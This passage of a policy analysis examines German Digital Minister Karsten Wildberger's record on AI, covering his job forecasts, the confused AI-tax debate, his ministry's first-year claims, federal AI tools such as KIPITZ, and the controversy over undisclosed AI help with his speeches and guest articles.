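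Civil-society groups complained that they had hardly been heard. Menhard writes that the organisers either did not invite them or moved them to side events. Kai Dittmann of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil-rights organisation, thought questions were missing from the debate, such as whether people can reach an authority online and whether their privacy is safe when they do. He said the answer to who benefits from AI should not come mainly "from CEOs on a state-funded stage". Horstmann found the debate largely empty and saw no positive vision of what AI should do for society. Leisegang adds that the environment, working life, education and consumer protection received little attention. He also objects to the government's plan to let AI companies train models on more personal data, because the dominant American and Chinese companies would profit most. This objection challenges Wildberger's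 argument that looser rules help German start-ups.

The complaint about the guest list is more convincing than Menhard's charge that Wildberger ignored social questions completely. The task force's report has chapters on society and safety. At the opening, according to dasTECHNO, he named cyberattacks as his greatest worry and demanded "clear limits, human control and independent tests" for AI systems that act on their own. He also announced that Germany had set up an AI safety institute, which is to work with Canada. He had not discussed such dangers in his March speech on the AI Act. Menhard also suggests, citing research by the watchdog LobbyControl, that personal ties to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, explain what the summit left out, but she does not say what those ties are. Wildberger's economic programme, which he had been presenting in much the same words for over a year, is enough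 to explain the omissions.

### Strong growth and a harder start for the young

Work was a marginal topic at the summit, but Wildberger talks about it often and does not play down the risk. In a guest article for the Frankfurter Allgemeine Sonntagszeitung, he predicted that AI would noticeably change the labour market within the year. Software would write most program code, AI agents would take over customer service and algorithms would handle routine legal work, according to news.osna.fm's *German Digital Minister Warns AI Will Rapidly Reshape Germany's Job Market*. He told Bild am Sonntag that AI would replace many programming jobs and also threatened call-centre staff (quoted in Basic Tutorials' *Digital Minister Wildberger*). In news.osna.fm's *Germany's Digital Minister Warns of AI‑Driven Job Losses*, he says the era of industry as a "job-making machine" is ending and asks employers,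 unions and civil society to plan together for the change.

Research by the Berlin institute DIW gives some support to his choice of programmers. It found that software development is the occupation AI could transform most. It also found that, within an occupation, simple tasks are more exposed than complex ones. For example, a bank adviser's work is more exposed than a finance director's. But AI can transform a job without eliminating it, and DIW's ranking does not predict how many jobs will disappear.

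In the optimistic half of his forecast, given on 1 December 2026, Wildberger called growth rates beyond the "four or five per cent" that some predict "totally realistic" and said he could imagine many new jobs in such a scenario. He named neither the forecasters nor a year. Germany has not sustained growth that high for decades, so the claim needs more support than he gave it. He made it conditional on companies and the state using AI in production on a quite different scale, and said "we are too slow" at that.

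In the same interview he described young people's entry into work as the greatest social challenge of the AI age and a "generational task". He said some industries were already hiring fewer beginners because machines do certain tasks better. He called for "different concepts, a different contract", so that young people learn and also get used to working. He did not say what the contract would contain.

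Both halves can be true, since new companies may create jobs while law firms and software houses stop hiring juniors. But the faster use of AI that he demands for the sake of growth also removes beginners' tasks, and may do so long before the new jobs arrive. He said Germany must first use the technology to generate growth, and then use the growth to help people through the change. Only after that would he discuss an unconditional basic income, which he now calls premature. This order offers little to someone who finishes university in 2027 and finds no first job, because they would need help before, by his own account, the money for it is there.

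### The AI tax

The most confused episode of his time in office concerned how to pay for that help. Both coalition parties were already discussing the question. The CDU's Economic Council, of which he had been a vice president, asked in *Künstliche Intelligenz, digitale Wertschöpfung und die Zukunft der Lohnarbeit* whether the gains from AI would still reach society mainly through wages or go increasingly to the owners of digital capital. The SPD labour minister, Bärbel Bas, wanted to skim off AI profits through taxes and spoke of "insane" differences within the coalition, according to *Ministerin Bas*.

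On 13 October 2026 the Tagesspiegel published an interview in which Wildberger seemed to side with her. "We must tax the extremely high revenue from this technology," he said, and use the money to finance the restructuring of the labour market, meaning retraining and new work, for instance in skilled trades or care. He added that companies must also pay taxes in Germany when growth and value arise there. *Wildberger und die KI-Steuer* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes both statements.

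News outlets turned this into a demand for a new tax within hours. ntv's *Wildberger fordert Steuer auf KI-Umsätze* (2026) appeared at 7.12 that morning, and the agency dpa-AFX ran a similar headline in *ROUNDUP* (2026). By the afternoon Wildberger was telling the broadcasters RTL and ntv: "I want growth through AI and am not talking about new taxes." He said growth would bring in more revenue without an additional tax, and "the other thing" could be discussed later. Asked whether the state should tax the technology giants above all, he said one could have that discussion. But according to *Wildberger setzt auf KI-Wachstum statt zusätzlicher KI-Steuer*, he also wondered how Germany could tax something when it had not mastered the value creation itself. At an employers' conference he said "We have enough taxes" and complained that his remarks had been shortened in a "difficult" way in the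 debate.

He has a small point. The headlines made his remark sound like a plan, although he gave no rate, tax base or timetable. But they reproduced what he had said, since "we must tax" revenue is a demand by any normal reading. His remark about paying taxes in Germany could even mean that foreign companies should pay existing taxes where they do business. His question about value creation is a weak reason to drop the idea, because a state can tax sales on its territory whether or not its own companies make the product, as it does with value added tax.

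Critics took the idea more seriously than he did. Cornelißen expects endless disputes over what counts as AI revenue once almost every program contains an AI model. A revenue tax would also hit European suppliers such as Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which Wildberger had praised in the same interview. It would hurt them more than their American rivals if they were still making losses, because a company owes a revenue tax even when it earns no profit. In *Experten zerlegen Vorstoß zur KI-Steuer*, the experts Kipper (2026) consulted for ntv warned that such a tax would miss the cause of the problem, threaten mid-sized firms and weaken Germany's competitiveness.

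The SPD's parliamentary group had proposed a different approach in September. It argued that the state may lose income tax on wages if machines take over more tasks, so it should finance the welfare system more broadly. Contributions would gradually come from all working people and from further sources of income and value creation. Cornelißen prefers this direction because the present system rewards automation. Social contributions come to about 42 per cent of gross pay in 2026. The employer pays half, and saves that half by replacing an employee with software. He suggests a levy on a company's wages and profits together, which would make firms with high profits and few staff pay more and would not require a definition of AI. Like Wildberger, the SPD group left the instrument and the rate open.

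By 21 November the coalition had still not agreed. Jirmann and Hauser (2026), in *Debatte*, list Family Minister Karin Prien and Wildberger as supporters of an AI tax, with Reiche and Merz against it and Klingbeil willing to have the proposals examined. Jirmann, who works for the tax-justice network Netzwerk Steuergerechtigkeit, rejects an AI tax and instead wants effective international rules against profit shifting, a tax on excess profits and one on billionaires. Wildberger counts as a supporter only if one goes by the Tagesspiegel interview and ignores his retreat from it. According to *Wildberger bremst Debatte um KI-Abgabe* (2026), he held in November that a tax was only a long-term option and that AI first had to come into use.

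## Cutting bureaucracy, and using AI in government and in his own speeches

Wildberger's plans for growth depend on an efficient state, and state modernisation is part of his ministry's name. In a budget speech published by the Bundesregierung, he said that a modern digital state that works well can win people back for the state and for democracy. He argued that governments earn trust by keeping promises and, above all, by putting things into practice. He made a similar case in *Zu Besuch beim Atlantic Council*, a speech at a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, where he said that "only a state that works efficiently" can provide the infrastructure, stability and trust that innovation needs.

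AI is one of his main tools for this. He wants it to help citizens make applications and officials check them. His theory of trust is plausible for people who deal with the state directly, such as a builder who waits months for a permit. It is less convincing for people who distrust the state because they reject its policies or cannot understand its decisions. A faulty AI system could increase the number of such people.

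### One year of the ministry, claim by claim

On 7 May 2026 the Bundestag debated the ministry's first year. In his speech, *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (Wildberger, 2026), the minister quoted a master craftswoman who had told him that people had heard promises before and wanted to see results. "That is exactly our yardstick," he said. Only some of the items he then listed meet that standard.

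His ministry had grown from seven people in an empty office to 550 staff from six ministries, though at its anniversary celebration on the same day Wildberger spoke of 500. Both numbers are below the 600 or so he had planned. Building a working ministry in a year is a feat of organisation, but the staff came from other departments, so their number does not show that the state has become smaller or faster. Wildberger himself said that setting up the ministry was not the goal.

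The 30 per cent cut in reporting duties, the information that companies and others must regularly send to authorities, is a target. Wildberger named it among the measures agreed in two modernisation programmes, one with the states and one for the federal administration, which the Bundestag debated on 17 October 2025. He did not say how many duties had been cut by May 2026, or what total the 30 per cent is measured against. Hours or euros saved would be a better measure of the relief for companies than the number of duties cut, because simplifying a form that every employer files each month could save far more than abolishing one that hardly anyone fills in.

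Wildberger said the government was already using AI to cut the work on complex infrastructure permits by more than 80 per cent. He named no authority, project or number of applications, and did not explain what he counted as work. An AI system that checks whether an application is complete might save 80 per cent of the work on that step, while environmental surveys, hearings and the legal decision take as long as before. Without those details, the figure is the ministry's claim about its own work and does not show that applicants get their permits sooner.

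The cabinet had adopted the bill for a law allowing experiments with rules (Bundeserprobungsgesetz) only the day before, and parliament still had to pass it. Wildberger said the law would create urgently needed room for experiments and so speed up innovation and the removal of red tape. He summed up this whole group of measures with the words "That is not administrative poetry, that is impact in everyday life", though the bill could not yet have had any such impact.

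Two smaller items in the speech are firmer. People had downloaded the digital vehicle registration document 1.5 million times in six months, and Germany had won a prize in Dubai for the best AI application in public administration. The downloads show demand for the document, but not how often people use it. The prize is outside recognition, but only for a single application, which he did not name.

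Outside judgements, such as heise online's cautious verdict on his first year, were less favourable than his own. The chambers of commerce and the AfD had both said that his AI supervision law involved too much administration, which is awkward for a minister who promises a leaner state. The AfD's complaint about the cost is only partly fair, because Wildberger could influence the cost of the system but could not avoid it altogether.

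### AI tools for officials and citizens

Federal officials can already use KIPITZ, the federal administration's central AI platform. In a reply to the Left party, the Bundesregierung (2026) said that KIPITZ runs in the data centres of the federal IT centre and sends no data to outside AI companies. Officials may use it for documents classified "for official use only", Germany's lowest level of secrecy. The platform is an example of the digital sovereignty Wildberger talks about, because the state controls where its data goes.

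Federal staff also use AI tools other than KIPITZ. The rules of the national metrology institute also cover ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude. The Finance Ministry allows public AI services only for information that is already public, and only without a personal login. When the Left party asked whether the government could rule out that outside AI software had processed classified documents, the government only referred to its description of KIPITZ, which shows that a safe option exists but not that everyone uses it.

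Training requirements also vary. Before using KIPITZ, Economy Ministry staff must earn an "AI driving licence" by completing five online modules, which take two hours in total and end in tests. The federal geoscience institute forbids any use of AI without suitable training. Customs officers may use only the AI systems prescribed for their work. These differences make sense where the work differs, but an official who changes departments may have to learn new rules for the same tool.

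The other projects are meant to change how authorities work together and how citizens reach them. Wildberger told parliament in March 2026 that the government invites young companies to help digitise the administration through the Agentic AI Hub. AI agents are systems that carry out several steps of a task on their own. The Deutschland-Stack is a common technical base of standards, cloud infrastructure and a platform for applications, so that each authority does not have to build its own. The Deutschland-App is one of the services planned on top of it. The BMDS (2026) described an AI-based platform and app that would let people apply for services in a conversation, in several languages, and would be accessible to disabled users. The AI would later help officials process the applications. In April 2026 the ministry was still building a prototype and could not give a firm cost.

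Menhard (2026), in *Digitalministerium will KI-Agenten für die Verwaltung*, argues that German authorities slow digitisation by keeping much of their knowledge in documents rather than machine-readable data, and that the ministry is promoting AI agents instead of solving this problem. She also argues that the agents are opaque and make too many mistakes. Her point about data is strong, because ordinary software can reliably use a birth date or an income stored as data, whereas an agent has to find and interpret it in a document each time. But converting old files takes years, and AI can help with that too. The error rate is a weaker objection, because models improve quickly. Opacity is harder to fix, and it matters most to someone who needs to know why an authority rejected their application.

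Members of parliament raised a related concern in a question published by the Bundestag, which the government answered on 27 August 2026. They feared that authorities might introduce AI to save time or money before settling who is responsible for a decision, how people can see their files and object, and who pays for mistakes. The government began its reply, much like its answer to the Left party a month earlier, by calling AI a key technology that a modern administration must use. That statement explains why the government wants AI in public offices, but not how a citizen can challenge an AI-assisted decision.

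### What Die Zeit found in his speeches

On 13 June 2026 the weekly newspaper Die Zeit reported that AI had apparently written large parts of several of Wildberger's speeches and two of his guest articles. For the investigation, *Das komfortable Gefühl einer in sich stimmigen Erzählung*, Endt, Will and Schach (2026) used Pangram, a program that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text. They also pointed to features typical of chatbot writing, such as frequent dashes and negations.

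Pangram rated 22 of 30 speeches as written by people and one as almost entirely AI-generated, according to InternetUA's *Міністр цифровізації Німеччини виступав з промовою, яку майже повністю згенерував ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the investigation. In the other seven, Pangram found passages that an AI had probably written. Four of the flagged speeches were to the Bundestag, according to *Nutzung von generativer Künstlicher Intelligenz durch die Bundesregierung*, a parliamentary question by the Left party (Lemke, Vogtschmidt and colleagues, 2026). InternetUA dates only one of those four. Kurier's *Deutscher Digitalminister Wildberger ließ Reden und Gastbeiträge von KI schreiben* (2026) gives details of the guest articles.

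| Text | Pangram's rating |
|---|---|
| Speech at the Atlantic Council, 24 July 2025 | Entirely or almost entirely AI |
| Guest article in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Sonntagszeitung (FAS), March 2026 | Mostly AI |
| Bundestag speech on the AI Act, 20 March 2026 | High probability of AI |
| Guest article in Handelsblatt, 4 April 2026 | Almost entirely AI |
| Three other Bundestag speeches | AI in part |

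Wildberger gave the Washington speech on 24 July 2025, eleven weeks after he took office, according to the recording's page, Atlantic Council's *Germany’s digital minister on Europe’s digital competitiveness* (2025). Kurier misdates it to July 2024, and dpa's *German digital minister faces scrutiny for use of AI in official texts* (2026) also gives 2024, when he still ran Ceconomy.

Pangram cannot prove who wrote a text, as Kurier notes, and some experts do not consider such software fully reliable, according to dpa. It analyzes only the wording. If a speechwriter gave a chatbot a detailed outline and asked for a finished draft, Pangram could flag the draft even though every idea came from a person. It might also flag text by someone who writes in stock phrases. But it did not flag 22 of the minister's speeches, so it was not simply reacting to political language.

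A ministry spokesman then confirmed to Die Zeit that "the texts mentioned were developed with the support of AI," adding that a human must always check, change and decide. This is better evidence than any software rating, but it does not show whether AI polished the texts or wrote them.

### The ministry's defence and the newspapers' response

ntv's *Digitalminister Wildberger ließ Texte von KI schreiben* (2026) reported that Wildberger was the second leading CDU politician to face such questions within a short time, after Thuringia's state premier Mario Voigt. In *Die Macht der Computer und die Ohnmacht der Politik*, Markwardt (2026) reported that speechwriters for leading politicians said AI had long been helping to write.

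The ministry had not told the newspapers about the AI. Its spokesman told dpa that the ministry regarded AI as a support tool comparable to word processing or research assistance. He said AI could be a "sparring partner" that structures ideas, suggests other wording or shortens a text, and that people checked everything for errors before publication. Wildberger described stricter limits when he spoke on the broadcaster RTL. According to osna.fm's *German Minister Defends AI Use in Speeches*, he said that the ideas, content and structure must come from a human, who reviews the result and remains fully responsible for it.

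The comparison with word processing is weak. A word processor does not suggest arguments or write paragraphs, and newspapers would have rules about one that did. The Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, which publishes the FAS, does not accept original contributions containing AI-generated text and removed his article from its website. Handelsblatt took its article down, checked it and put it back with a note about the AI, according to Kammer (2026), in *FAS nimmt Gastbeitrag von Digitalminister offline*.

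German media disagree about how strict such rules should be. DW's *Germany's media rocked by AI scandal* (2026) reports that the German Press Council, the press's self-regulatory body, sees no need for a duty to label AI texts, because the newsroom is responsible for whatever it prints. Mathias Döpfner, head of the publisher Axel Springer, criticised the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung for deleting a similar article by Voigt. But the media researcher Vera Katzenberger of Leipzig University thinks that anyone who submits a guest article should disclose whether and how they used AI. Her rule would let each newspaper apply its own policy, because editors cannot do so without knowing that a text came from a chatbot.

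### What the government would not say

In December 2025 Wildberger told Die Zeit that he often spent one or two hours a day with AI chatbots. Someone then requested his chat records under Germany's freedom of information law. In early February 2026 the ministry replied that he had "so far used no AI chatbots" in his role as minister. By then he had given the Washington speech, which the ministry later said it had prepared with AI.

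Both statements can be true if his speechwriters used the AI and he used chatbots only in private. But in June the spokesman said, "Yes, Federal Minister Dr. Karsten Wildberger also uses AI as a working tool." That is hard to reconcile with this explanation unless he started using it for work after February. The Left party asked the government whether he had used chatbots or other generative AI on official business. On 31 July 2026 the government replied by referring to its other answers, none of which settles the question.

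The Left party also asked which speeches and articles AI had helped to write, which models the ministry had used and with what instructions, and what it had kept on file. The government named no speech, model or instruction. It described the instructions and the extent of AI use as intermediate results of internal work, and said it had no further information. The BMDS, which sent the reply on the government's behalf, also said that Wildberger "deals transparently with the use of AI", and pointed to his interviews and to a statement on the ministry's website about AI in his speeches and guest articles.

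The instructions given to the AI would settle the argument, because they would show whether a speechwriter gave it a worked-out position to put into words or simply asked for a speech on digital sovereignty. Wildberger's defence depends on the speechwriter having supplied the position. Ministries have good reasons to keep drafts confidential, since officials need room to try out ideas, but the government could have named the texts and models without revealing any drafts.

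### Responsibility and openness

The government's legal case is fairly strong. The AI Act requires those who publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest to say so, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This duty did not yet apply when Wildberger's texts appeared. The government also relies on the federal guidelines for AI in the administration, available on the BMDS website. Under these guidelines, staff should check AI-generated content and, as the government reads them, normally don't have to label it once they have done so.

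The same guidelines also advise openness about AI because it can strengthen public trust in the state's use of the technology, "especially in communication with the outside", which includes a minister's speeches and newspaper articles. Some of Wildberger's colleagues go further than he does. The Finance Ministry's internal rules on AI, for example, include labelling duties. Wildberger's own theory, that trust comes from delivery, leaves out the role of openness that the guidelines describe. People who learn from a newspaper that a chatbot helped to write the digital minister's warnings about AI may trust the next warning less, however well the state delivers.

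The defence that a human remains responsible is good enough for the speeches, because politicians have long read out other people's words and the public holds them to what they say, whoever drafted it. It is weaker for the guest articles. Readers expect an author's own argument, and the newspapers could not apply their rules because the ministry had not disclosed the use of AI. A short note to the editors would have been easy, and it would have let a minister who wants Germans to use AI show them how to do so openly.

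The affair also makes the wording of these texts weaker evidence of what Wildberger himself thinks. They still stand as statements of policy, since he delivered or signed them and has not disowned them. The speech of 20 March, which Pangram gave a high rating, includes his line about safety as a moat and his warning that children should not hand over their thinking to chatbots, and nobody outside the ministry knows who came up with either. The FAS article seems to be the one in which he predicted that AI would change the labour market within the year.

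Positions that he also defends when answering questions are more reliable evidence of his views. These include his objection to early regulation, which he made in interviews as well as in the March speech, and his worry about young people's first jobs. Live interviews are the best check, because German politicians often approve their quotations before a newspaper prints an interview. His actions in office are even better evidence than interviews. The KI-MIG shows which supervisors he wanted, whether a person or AI wrote the speech that introduced it.
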